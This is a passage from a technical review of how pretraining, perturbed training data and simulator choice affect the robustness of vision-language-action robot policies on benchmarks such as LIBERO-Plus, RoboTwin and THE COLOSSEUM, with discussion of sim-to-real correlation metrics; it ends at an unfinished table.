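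But pretraining on varied robot data doesn't guarantee that a policy will tolerate moved cameras. Xu and colleagues also pretrained APT on DROID, along with three other large datasets, and gave it a wrist camera, yet it solves only 31.8% of the LIBERO-Plus camera variants. The 58-point gain is therefore specific to one network and training recipe, and other networks may gain far less from similar data.

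### PLaW-VLA's shrinking advantage

The PLaW-VLA policy predicts features of future images and uses them to choose its actions. *PLaW-VLA* compares a version with two extra pretraining stages to one with neither. In the first stage, the part that predicts features learns from videos of robots and people, without action labels. In the second, the whole policy learns from robot demonstrations.

The vision-language and action parts start from the weights of $\pi_{0.5}$, which is already extensively pretrained. The comparison therefore measures the effect of additional pretraining, which depends on how long the policy then trains on LIBERO. All values are percentages.

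| Fine-tuning steps | Extra pretraining | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | No | 94.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| 30,000 | Yes | 97.4 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| 50,000 | No | 96.0 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| 50,000 | Yes | 97.0 | 70.6 | 72.8 |

With more fine-tuning, the other version largely catches up, and the gain on LIBERO-Plus shrinks from 11.9 points to 2.8. TBD-VLA's 17-point gain was measured at only one stopping point and might also shrink with more fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning processed about 5.8 million samples, compared with 7.7 million for PLaW-VLA at 30,000 steps and 12.8 million at 50,000. This comparison is only a rough guide, because different models learn at different rates.

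At 50,000 steps, the extra pretraining adds 9.2 points for reworded instructions, 8.9 for new layouts and 5.2 for new starting poses. It adds only 0.5 for moved cameras and lowers the score by 8.1 under sensor noise. This pattern is nearly the reverse of TBD-VLA's. *PLaW-VLA* attributes the policy's general weakness under noise to errors in predicting future features from corrupted images. The policy makes these predictions with or without the extra pretraining, so the errors explain the 8.1-point drop only if pretraining made the policy rely more on its predictions.

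The robot demonstrations seem to matter more than the videos. At 30,000 training steps, success on LIBERO-Plus is 6.7 points lower without the robot stage and 3.7 points lower without the video stage. But the pretraining data also include LIBERO-90, the 90 LIBERO tasks outside the usual test. These tasks make up less than 0.2% of the frames, but they show the same simulated robot in similar scenes, so they could contribute more than their share.

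### From clean scenes to randomized ones

CogACT2 provides the clearest evidence that pretraining can improve robustness separately from ordinary task skill. Liang and colleagues trained it on 50 clean-scene demonstrations of each RoboTwin task, then tested it in clean scenes and in scenes with randomly varied appearance and clutter.

| Robot-action pretraining | Clean scenes (%) | Randomized scenes (%) | Drop (points) |
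|---|---|---|---|
| No | 86.9 | 39.0 | 47.9 |
| Yes | 90.4 | 74.0 | 16.4 |

The unpretrained score in randomized scenes is calculated from the reported gain of 35.0 points. Pretraining adds only 3.5 points in clean scenes, so a general improvement in the policy would not explain the larger gain in randomized scenes. Testing only in clean scenes would have missed almost all of the benefit.

The pretraining mixed robot demonstrations, still images and videos of human hands in a ratio of 15 to 3 to 1. About 70% of the 9,844 hours of robot data came from simulators. Because the policy trained on so much varied simulation, RoboTwin's randomized scenes may be closer to its training data than to that of a policy trained only on clean scenes. The result still shows useful transfer, because the pretraining data came from other sources, but it may be weaker evidence of transfer to a very different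 kind of image.

Liang and colleagues developed ImageAct to use the still images. It draws a virtual robot into a photograph, estimates where an object is in three dimensions, and calculates a movement toward it. In shorter pretraining runs, success in randomized scenes was 61.9% without these images and between 64.4% and 67.1% with them, depending on how often they appeared. The policy pretrained without the images still scored nearly 23 percentage points higher than the unpretrained one, so most of the benefit came from the robot demonstrations and human videos.

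The same images lowered success when Liang and colleagues used them to train the model to write down the locations of objects. Success was 59.2% in randomized scenes and 85.1% in clean ones, compared with 61.9% and 87.9% without the images. They tried only one training recipe, so such training may not always be harmful, but the result shows that more vision-language training doesn't necessarily improve control.

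Liang and colleagues also compared two vision-language models as the base for their policy. With RynnBrain1.1-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, the policy's success rates were 89.5% and 89.2% in clean scenes, and the gap was slightly larger in randomized scenes, at 64.4% and 61.5%. This comparison doesn't measure the value of web pretraining itself, because both models had it. A direct test would train the same architecture from random weights, but that might need far more robot data to work at all.

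### Pretraining the action part

APT is designed to make policies follow unfamiliar instructions. As in *LangForce*, the argument by Xu and colleagues starts from the observation that the image $v$ in robot data often reveals the instruction $\ell$, so the conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. For an action $a$, it follows that

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) = I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v) \le \varepsilon.$$

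The left side measures how much the instruction improves action prediction. If this improvement is tiny, a policy can reach almost the lowest possible training loss from images alone. Xu and colleagues argue that a randomly initialized action module tends to learn this shortcut, and that its early errors also damage the vision-language model's language abilities.

Their remedy has two stages before the usual fine-tuning:

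1. They freeze the vision-language model, hide the instruction from the action part and train half of its layers to predict actions from images.
2. They add the remaining layers, reveal the instruction and train the action part on the full data. The vision-language model can learn too or remain protected.

After the first stage, the action part has learned what it can from images, so further improvement should come from the instruction. The inequality still limits that improvement to at most $\varepsilon$, so the instruction provides only a weak training signal in the second stage too. The case for APT therefore depends on its experiments.

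Xu and colleagues tested four versions on a simulated task in which the instruction names one of several objects to pick up. The table gives their success rates in percent. "Protected" means errors in the predicted actions cannot change the vision-language model.

| Vision-language model | Action pretraining | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects, background and lighting |
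|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly | No | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Trained jointly | Yes | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| Protected | No | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Protected | Yes | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |

Action pretraining improves the scores in every column and helps most with objects and containers that are new to the policy. Without action pretraining, protecting the vision-language model makes little difference to most scores but lowers success with new containers from 66% to 40%. Preserving what the model learned from the web is evidently not enough if the action part can't use it.

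The evidence for visual robustness is weaker. The last column adds a new background and lighting to the new objects. Without action pretraining, this change lowers success by 22 points with joint training and 18 with protection. With action pretraining, the drops are 26 and 12 points. The pretrained policies therefore succeed more often in changed surroundings mainly because they handle new objects better. The first stage also adds 100,000 training steps, so some of the gain may come from more training, unless the one-stage versions trained longer to compensate.

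The order of training seems to help even without large datasets. A version trained in both stages on only the task's own demonstrations kept part of the benefit, but it did much worse than the fully pretrained version on new objects.

### ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ under visual changes

Colosseum V2 suggests that large-scale pretraining improves robustness, but its comparison is not matched. Morgan and colleagues found that visual changes lowered ACT's success by 28.6% with one arm and 29.1% with two, while the pretrained $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 7.7% and 9.9%. However, ACT succeeded more often without perturbations, in 29.2% of episodes with one arm and 44.5% with two, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

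The visual losses may be in percentage points, because the accompanying chart shows changes in raw success rates. If so, the contrast is partly because $\pi_{0.5}$ has fewer successes to lose, especially with two arms. Dividing the losses by the overall clean success rates wouldn't reliably give the fraction of successes retained, because the averages leave out tasks with a clean success rate below 10%.

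Morgan and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ benefits from its pretraining on web data and from its larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters compared with 11 million in ACT's. The comparison can't separate these two effects. The fine-tuning also differed. ACT processed 256 samples per update and $\pi_{0.5}$ only four, so over all of training ACT processed about 17 times as many samples as $\pi_{0.5}$ with one arm and 59 times as many with two arms.

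This difference could also explain both results, because a policy with so much less training on the benchmark may be both worse at its tasks and less dependent on their exact appearance. Training $\pi_{0.5}$ for longer would show whether its clean success rises and whether its tolerance of visual changes then declines.

### After fine-tuning on one task

The gains for TBD-VLA, PLaW-VLA and CogACT2 all remained after fine-tuning on 40 or 50 tasks. Fine-tuning on one task can be much more damaging. In experiments by Ide and colleagues, it made $\pi_{0.5}$ perform worse on moved targets.

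Every training method lowered success on moved targets, although the methods differed in their scripted demonstrations, which parts of the network they updated and how many updates they made. In 15 of the 21 combinations of task and method, the data were precise enough to show that the standard success rate had changed by less than ten points in either direction, so a team that checked only that rate would have seen little sign of the drop on moved targets.

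The recalculated scaling statistics can add to the damage. In a common scheme, the software converts the network's output $\hat a$ into a robot action by

$$a = \mu + \sigma \hat a,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the actions in the training data. Demonstrations of a single task may contain a narrower range of movements. If recalculating the statistics halves $\sigma$, the same output moves the hand only half as far from the average, although nothing in the network has changed.

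Even with the original statistics, the new weights sharply reduced success on moved targets, whether the policy executed five or ten actions between images. Under standard conditions, the success rate was 100% on two of the three tasks and 74.3% on the third.

Fine-tuning on LIBERO's human demonstrations of one task at a time reduced success on moved targets much less, and standard success fell by only 0.9 points on average. Human movements may be more varied than scripted ones, which could make the policy less likely to settle on one path. A simpler possible explanation is that the starting version of $\pi_{0.5}$ had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO, probably on these same demonstrations, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

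That earlier fine-tuning also makes it hard to say how much of the lost ability came from large-scale pretraining. Repeating the experiment with the version of $\pi_{0.5}$ from before any LIBERO training, once with human demonstrations and once with scripted ones, would help separate these explanations.

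## Training on perturbed simulation data

Developers can also train a policy on the perturbations themselves, using the same software that moves a camera or repaints a wall in a test scene. This training greatly improves performance on some of the perturbations it covers, but it also changes what the test measures.

In the earlier example, a policy turns on a stove in 98% of midday trials but only 40% with the curtains drawn. Suppose its developers add demonstrations with the curtains drawn, and the second figure rises to 95%. The robot is now more useful in a dim kitchen, but the test now measures how well the policy learned one more condition rather than how it copes with a change it has never practised. The new score is therefore a poor guide to how the policy would handle an unfamiliar knob. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once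 it becomes a target.

### Training on LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues made training data for LIBERO-Plus by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes. They collected 2,400 trajectories with added objects and 4,000 for each of five other perturbation families, and kept more than 20,000 after filtering. The textures, added objects and noise settings differed from those in the test, and the camera angles were 5° away from the test angles. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on this data for 100,000 steps. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of this model and the version trained jointly on the four standard suites.

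| Family | Standard training | Perturbed training | Gain (points) | In the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 | Added objects only |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 | No |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 | Yes |
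| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 | |

About half of the additional successes come from camera variants. More than half of the remaining failures come from starting-pose variants, which were not in the training data.

Success with new starting poses still rose by 8.6 points, although the training didn't cover this perturbation family. The training may have transferred, but its extra length could also explain the gain, because Fei and colleagues report no control that received the same amount of extra training on unperturbed scenes. The gain brought the joint model only to about the level of the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT networks, each trained on one standard suite, which succeed with 31.9% of the new starting poses.

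The uneven gains are partly due to how Fei and colleagues made the data. Replay works only when the recorded motion is still correct, so it can provide many examples of changes a policy should ignore, but few of changes that require a different motion.

### Demonstrations for moved objects

*RageVLA* solves this problem by adapting the motion to the new scene. Its software divides each LIBERO demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and links each phase to an object. Let $T_o$ be the object's recorded position and orientation, $\tilde T_o$ its new ones, and $T_{e,t}$ those of the robot's hand at step $t$. The hand's new position and orientation are

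$$\tilde T_{e,t} = \tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_{e,t}.$$

The product $T_o^{-1}T_{e,t}$ describes the hand relative to the object, so the hand approaches a bowl the same way wherever the bowl stands. The software joins the phases with interpolated movements, simulates the whole trajectory and keeps it only if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training trajectories, which also include new environments, table surfaces and paraphrased instructions.

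On LIBERO-PRO's moved objects, the resulting policy succeeds in 53% of episodes on Spatial, 51% on Long and 94% on Object. No earlier VLA model in the comparison exceeds 20% on any of these. The policy also receives a list of object positions from a separate vision network. When the developers shuffled the positions in this list but left the camera images unchanged, success on standard LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy therefore uses the list, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the varied data.

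Training didn't use LIBERO-PRO's files, but it placed objects at random, which can produce the same kinds of layout as the test. The high scores therefore show that a policy can learn to handle moved objects, but not how it would handle kinds of change it wasn't trained on. *RageVLA* didn't vary object colours or textures in training, and it links a weak score on altered objects in the Long suite to that omission.

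### Three kinds of training on one leaderboard

LIBERO-Plus doesn't restrict training data, so a published score can come from any of three situations:

- No perturbed training: the policy learns the tasks from standard LIBERO demonstrations.
- Training on the same families: the policy practises camera changes, for example, and the test uses other camera changes.
- Training on different families: the policy practises lighting changes, for example, and the test moves the camera.

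In October 2026, Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 80.0% for their version of ABot-M0, the best-documented recent result without training on perturbed data. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5%, also without adaptation to LIBERO-Plus. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 77.3% for FLOWMEM, a policy trained separately on each standard suite. The table gives success rates in percent.

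| Policy | Perturbed training | All variants | Camera | Starting pose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-VLA | None | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | *Leap-VLA* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | Fei and colleagues |
| FLOWMEM | None | 77.3 | 88.4 | 36.6 | *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* |
| ABot-M0 | None | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | Ma and colleagues |
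| OpenVLA-OFT, perturbed | Same families, except starting pose | 79.5 | 92.8 | 30.3 | Fei and colleagues |

The overall scores of ABot-M0 and the OpenVLA-OFT trained on perturbed data differ by only half a point, but ABot-M0 solves twice as many of the starting-pose variants, while OpenVLA-OFT scores 27 points higher on camera changes. The overall scores are therefore little help in choosing between them for a robot with a fixed camera and a variable starting pose.

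Uneven scores across perturbation types don't show how a policy was trained. FLOWMEM, which was not trained on perturbed data, does nearly as well on camera changes as the version of OpenVLA-OFT that was, and almost as badly on starting poses.

CogACT2 scores 94.6%, well above every policy in the table. Liang and colleagues didn't tailor its pretraining data to any target benchmark, but about 70% of the robot data came from simulators. If those simulated scenes varied the camera, lighting and clutter, CogACT2 was trained on some of the test's perturbation families before it was trained on LIBERO. It is therefore hard to assign to one of the three groups.

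There seems to be no published LIBERO-Plus total score for a policy trained only on perturbation families other than those it was tested on. The nearest evidence is the starting-pose result from Fei and colleagues' experiment, which showed a small gain but had no control.

### Transfer to moved targets

Ide and colleagues found more encouraging evidence of transfer when they tested two versions of SmolVLA. One version, SmolVLA-LP, had trained on LIBERO-Plus data, whose published training set contains no moved targets. They moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and ran both models at two execution horizons. All values are percentages.

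| Horizon | Policy | Standard positions | Moved targets | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (default) | SmolVLA | 74.8 | 13.3 | 18 |
| 50 (default) | SmolVLA-LP | 87.2 | 16.4 | 19 |
| 10 | SmolVLA | 94.3 | 36.9 | 39 |
| 10 | SmolVLA-LP | 98.5 | 61.0 | 62 |

With a horizon of ten, SmolVLA-LP's success rate is 24 points higher on moved targets but only four points higher on standard positions. One possible explanation is that training with varied cameras and backgrounds makes it harder for the model to rely on fixed image positions, so it learns to locate objects better. A general improvement at the tasks can't easily explain why the gain is so much larger on moved targets.

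At the default horizon, this advantage almost disappears, and the two models retain about the same share of their standard success. Better vision may not help much when a policy can so rarely correct its aim. The benefit of perturbed training can therefore depend on the horizon, which is set at run time.

The two models may also differ in how long they trained or what else they trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LIBERO-Plus data. The apparent benefit doesn't extend to every change, since extra words after the instruction hurt SmolVLA-LP even more than SmolVLA.

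### Domain randomization in RoboTwin 2.0

RoboTwin 2.0 offers randomized scenes for both training and testing. Its generator uses domain randomization, varying the textures, lighting, clutter, table height and instruction wording between demonstrations. If the table is oak in one demonstration and blue plastic in the next, its appearance no longer helps to predict the right movement. A different table height also changes how far the arm must reach down, so the data contain new motions as well as new images.

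Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, list published results for $\pi_{0.5}$ with and without randomized training. Success rates are in percent.

| Training scenes | Clean test scenes | Randomized test scenes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 70.7 | 46.0 | 24.7 |
| Clean and randomized | 82.7 | 76.8 | 5.9 |

Randomized training closes most of the gap, but success in clean scenes also rises by 12 points, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from having more demonstrations. Ma and colleagues' mixed training set contains 550 trajectories per task (27,500 in total), whereas Liang and colleagues used 50 per task for clean-only training. A fairer test of the effect of variety would compare 550 randomized demonstrations per task with 550 clean ones.

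Ma and colleagues trained six versions of ABot-M0 on the mixed data, using vision-language models of different sizes. Each version's scores in clean and randomized test scenes differed by at most 0.8 points. The randomized scenes are no longer unfamiliar to these policies, and Ma and colleagues caution that such scores don't show generalization from clean training. Likewise, mixed training raises CogACT2's score in randomized scenes from 74.0% to 95.3%, but only the lower figure measures how it copes with unfamiliar variation.

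### Reinforcement learning with noise

The training methods so far all imitate successful demonstrations. RobustVLA, whose action-noise tests appeared earlier, instead improves a trained policy through its own attempts. Zhang and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. The policy attempts a task several times from the same starting scene, with noise added to its images and actions. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0.
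2. The software compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. The update makes actions from better-than-average attempts more likely.
3. Two penalties limit how the policy can change during the update.
4. In a version called RobustVLA-C, the software raises the noise when recent success is high and lowers it when success is low.

Leaving out a cap on the first penalty, training minimizes

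$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_s \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\big\|^2 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The first penalty grows when a small change in the input $s$ would greatly change the probability of the action $a$. The second compares the average action $\mu_\theta$ with that of the policy before the update, $\mu_{\theta^-}$. It keeps the policy from changing abruptly during training but doesn't directly make the arm's movements smoother.

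Zhang and colleagues motivate the penalties with an upper bound on how much reward a policy loses relative to an expert. The bound is proportional to

$$L_f^{H}\Big(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i \delta_i + \lambda\epsilon_s + \sigma\sqrt{d}\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the policy's initial error, $\delta_i$ the size of each update, $\lambda$ the sensitivity to input changes, $\epsilon_s$ the size of those changes, and $\sigma$ the noise in each of $d$ action dimensions. The factor $L_f^H$ describes how errors can grow over $H$ steps. If errors grow by 5% per step, this factor reaches about 17,000 after 200 steps, so the bound is far too loose to predict success rates. It does show why lower sensitivity might help with noisy images, but the penalties do not affect the action-noise term.

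The gains are small when images or actions are disturbed separately. RobustVLA averages 82.5% under five image changes, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, a similar method without the penalties. Under action noise it averages 54.8%, compared with 53.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. The next table gives success rates (%) when rotated images and action noise are combined.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA-C |
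|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.2 | 86.0 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| Object | 71.2 | 72.2 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Goal | 81.6 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 79.2 |
| Long | 40.8 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Average | 69.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 82.1 |

Most of the improvement over OpenVLA-OFT comes with reinforcement learning itself, mainly on the long tasks. RobustVLA is only half a point ahead of RIPT-VLA on average. Adjusting the noise adds another 3.4 points, nearly all from the Object suite. RobustVLA also trains with image and action noise, so these tests mostly measure performance on the kinds of perturbation it was trained on.

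Penalizing a policy's sensitivity to image changes may make it respond too little to changes that matter. If a bowl moves, for example, the policy may reach for the old position. A test with only irrelevant changes wouldn't detect this problem.

### PerturBot

The *PerturBot* method addresses this by making misleading cues less useful in training. In ordinary demonstrations, for instance, the target fills the wrist camera's view as the hand approaches it. A policy can then learn to grasp whatever looks largest in that view and still match every recorded action. Liu and colleagues describe such a shortcut with conditional mutual information. If $d$ is the decision, $s$ the shortcut and $e$ the evidence that should determine the decision, the problem is that

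$$I(d; e \mid s) \approx 0.$$

Once the policy has the shortcut, the evidence adds almost nothing to its predictions. More demonstrations of the same kind leave this unchanged, so PerturBot makes three changes to the training data:

- It inserts a distractor into the wrist images, away from the path of the grasp. The recorded action remains correct, but the largest object is no longer always the target.
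- A vision-language model writes more detailed instructions that name the hand, the movement, and the object's appearance and position.
- It adds segments of random movement and failed attempts, labelled with what the arm actually does. For example, part of a failed grasp may become an example of moving the empty gripper left and opening it.

Liu and colleagues tested these changes with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot, in 50 pick-and-place scenes with unfamiliar layouts. Success rose from 42% to 84%, compared with 48% after doubling the ordinary demonstrations and 44% with generic image noise and dropout. In separate trials, the robot went for a distractor 20% of the time, down from 68%, and still selected the requested object 90% of the time.

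Removing the wrist camera reduced distractor errors even further, to 12%, but the robot then selected the requested object in only 48% of trials. To detect such false robustness, Liu and colleagues combine two quantities into a score called GroundFscore:

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

$R$ measures how much the policy's action changes when it should stay the same, and $S$ measures how much of a required change the policy makes. A policy that ignores its input has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

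PerturBot also helps in simulation. After training on clean RoboTwin scenes, it succeeds in 58.2% of randomized ones, compared with 49.8% when trained without the wrist-view distractors. This is some of the better evidence for transfer between perturbation families, because the distractors don't change the lighting, the table height or the wording of instructions. But the randomized scenes also contain clutter, which resembles the distractors, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from it. Separate tests with only new lighting or only new clutter would show how far the training transfers.

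### Keeping scores interpretable

The simplest way to keep teams from training on the test's perturbations during benchmark training is to require fixed data, such as THE COLOSSEUM's unperturbed demonstrations. This rule doesn't cover pretraining data, which may include millions of varied scenes. It also excludes methods such as PerturBot, although working robots may need varied training. A benchmark could allow both approaches by ranking methods trained on fixed data separately from those with open training.

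The open ranking would be more informative if models were tested on perturbation families held out of training. For LIBERO-Plus, a team could train on six of the seven families, test on the seventh, and repeat this for each family. Matched training runs with the same amount of unperturbed data would show how much of any gain comes from longer training.

Holding out particular values within a perturbation family is a weaker safeguard. In Fei and colleagues' experiment, the training cameras were 5° from the test cameras. A policy that reused the movement rule for a view 5° away would miss a bowl at a distance of 30 centimetres by less than three centimetres, so it might still grasp the bowl without having learned a rule that works for every viewpoint.

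Private test scenes prevent developers from training on the exact test or choosing the saved version of a model that does best on it. The organizers would have to run the policies themselves and limit submissions, since developers can learn about the test from repeated scores. If the scene generator is public, teams can still produce millions of similar scenes to train on. Private scenes therefore work best when the organizers also keep at least one perturbation family secret.

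Disclosure takes much less work. *Leap-VLA* compares its score with those of other models trained without LIBERO-Plus data, and *MachEmbodied-U0* says that it used the same trained network for standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. Ide and colleagues recommend reporting the initial states, the exact instruction text, the execution horizon, the time limit and the rule for choosing the saved model. If papers also listed the perturbation families in both pretraining and fine-tuning, readers could sort scores into the three groups.

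Papers should also state which test variants they use. Yu and colleagues ran their own policies on a sample of LIBERO-Plus but also list published scores from the full set, so a small difference between their scores and the published ones could come from the choice of variants.

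## Agreement between simulated and real-robot results

Researchers have repeated only a few simulated perturbation tests on real robots. In those comparisons, simulators have been better at predicting which perturbations do the most harm than at predicting how often a robot succeeds. Most comparisons cover a few tasks and at most five policies, so chance could account for much of the agreement or disagreement.

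### What agreement can mean

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated episodes and 60% of real ones, and dim light lowers these rates to 40% and 30%. The simulator gets both real rates wrong, but it correctly predicts that dim light costs the policy half of its successes. A simulator might predict any of four things:

- Absolute success: how often a policy succeeds in a given condition.
- Retention: the share of success that remains under each perturbation.
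- The order of perturbations, from mild to harmful.
- The order of policies, from best to worst.

For absolute success, the Colosseum papers use the coefficient of determination, which measures how well a straight line predicts one set of rates from the other:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a measured rate, $\hat y_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average rate. A value of 1 means every point lies on the line. For a best-fit line, $R^2$ is the square of Pearson's correlation $r$, which many other papers report. Both are lenient, because a simulator whose rates are always 30 points too high still scores 1.

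Rank correlation compares only orders. Spearman's version for $n$ policies without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s simulated and real ranks. The same formula works for ranking perturbations. It ignores the size of the gaps, so swapping two nearly equal policies counts as much as swapping a good one with a bad one.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), the paper that introduced SimplerEnv, therefore proposes the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

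$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

$R_i$ and $S_i$ are policy $i$'s real and simulated success rates. The bracketed term is 1 when the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each ranking error is weighted by the difference between the two policies' real success rates, and each policy contributes its largest such error.

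If three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 30%, a simulator that swaps the top two in its ranking and one that swaps the bottom two both have a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.5. MMRV is 0.03 for the first swap, which is harmless, and 0.30 for the second, which is serious. A low MMRV is weaker evidence of agreement when all the policies have similar real success rates, because no ranking error can then be large.

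None of these measures tests retention directly. The simplest check is the average gap between simulated and real retention.

### The two Colosseum checks

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of THE COLOSSEUM's tasks for a real Franka arm, using 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. The robot had to fit an object onto a square peg, slide a block to a target, scoop with a spatula and set up chess pieces. They trained one PerAct policy on five real demonstrations per task and another in simulation on the same four tasks. They tested both under each perturbation, with ten episodes in each of three runs. They describe real versions of twelve of the fourteen perturbation factors, all except mass and friction, with only two variations of each.

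Without perturbations, the two policies' success rates differed by 6.67 points. Under perturbations, the reported $R^2$ was 0.614, apparently an average over the factors. The $R^2$ for individual factors was 0.74 to 0.94 for seven of them, including light colour, table colour and distractors, but 0.46 to 0.52 for the colour of the handled object, table texture and camera pose.

These $R^2$ values compare success rates across tasks for one perturbation at a time. A high value for coloured light means that tasks that are hard under it in simulation are also hard in reality. It doesn't show that coloured light reduces success by the same proportion in both. Conversely, when the table texture changed, the policies' average success rates in simulation and reality were within five points of each other, even though the $R^2$ was modest.

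The real-robot tests support one of the suite's main findings from simulation, that changing the handled object's colour affects success much more than changing its size. On the real robot, repainting the object lowered success by 82.6%, while resizing it raised success by 4.3%.

This check compares two networks trained on different data, so it can show that the same learning method is fragile in similar ways in both settings, but not how well a simulator predicts a particular network's behaviour.

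For Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues set up five tasks on a real robot: lifting a cube, rotating an arrow, standing a peg upright, taking a dish from a rack, and taking a soda can from a cabinet. They trained one ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task. It ran 20 trials of each task in each of seven conditions, 700 in all. The conditions were no change, a blank instruction, a resized object, and a new colour for the object, table, background or light.

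Across the 35 pairs of task and condition, $R^2$ for absolute success is 0.49. The best-fit line is

$$s_{\text{sim}} = 0.86\,s_{\text{real}} + 15.1,$$

so a real success rate of 20% corresponds to about 32% in simulation, and 80% corresponds to about 84%. The simulator is too optimistic, mainly about the hard cases.

Some of the scatter comes from having only 20 trials. If the true success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points across the 35 pairs, even a perfect simulator would reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.87. Most of the gap between 0.87 and the observed 0.49 would then reflect actual disagreement between the simulated and real-robot results.

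Simulation and hardware agree better on retention, with an average gap of 12.3 percentage points. If that average includes the unperturbed condition, where retention is 100% by definition, the average gap for the six changes is about 14 points. A simulator this accurate can usually distinguish 90% retention from 50%, but not 85% from 75%. The blank instruction adds little evidence because ACT seems to ignore its instructions.

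### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a single policy

Pooling tasks of different difficulty can produce a high $R^2$ even when a simulator incorrectly predicts the effect of every perturbation. All values in this invented example are success rates in percent.

| Task | Condition | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No change | 90 | 90 |
| Easy | New light | 80 | 90 |
| Easy | New table | 90 | 80 |
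| Hard | No change | 30 | 30 |
| Hard | New light | 20 | 30 |
| Hard | New table | 30 | 20 |

In simulation, the success rate falls only when the lighting changes, but on the real robot it falls only when the table changes. The $R^2$ between simulated and real success rates is still 0.93, because most of the variation is between the easy task and the hard one. Subtracting each task's average from its success rates before comparing them would reveal this disagreement.

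The choice of tasks can also lower the correlation between simulated and real success. *X2Real* (2026) tests one policy, Wall-oss-0.5, in a simulated copy of a real test booth. The correlation is 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks.

Colosseum V2 also compares simulated and real results for only one policy, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't test whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. Suppose ACT succeeds in half of its episodes in both settings. A second policy, pretrained on real photographs, might succeed 60% of the time on the robot but only 30% in the simulator because the rendered images differ from those photographs. The simulator would then rank the two policies in the wrong order, even though it predicted ACT's success rate exactly.

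### Five policies in three simulators

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) tested three VLA models in nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real episodes, covering seven tasks and five visual and behavioural perturbations. They scored progress through stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting, rather than success. Simulated and real progress correlated strongly under each perturbation and were roughly equal. However, these correlations also pool different tasks.

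*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It pairs nine real tabletop tasks with versions in three simulators (REALM, SimplerEnv and VLA-Arena). The tasks include picking and placing, rotating objects, and opening and closing things. It tests five policies: GR00T N1.6, GR00T N1.7, $\pi_{0.5}$, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST. Each policy ran 20 simulated and five real episodes per task and perturbation type, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes.

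The perturbations are visual changes (blur, contrast and lighting), new layouts, reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects. SimplerEnv lacks the unfamiliar-object test and the two rotation tasks. The next table gives Spearman's $\rho$ between the five policies' rankings in simulation and on the real robot, with the average MMRV in the last column.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average | MMRV |
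|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
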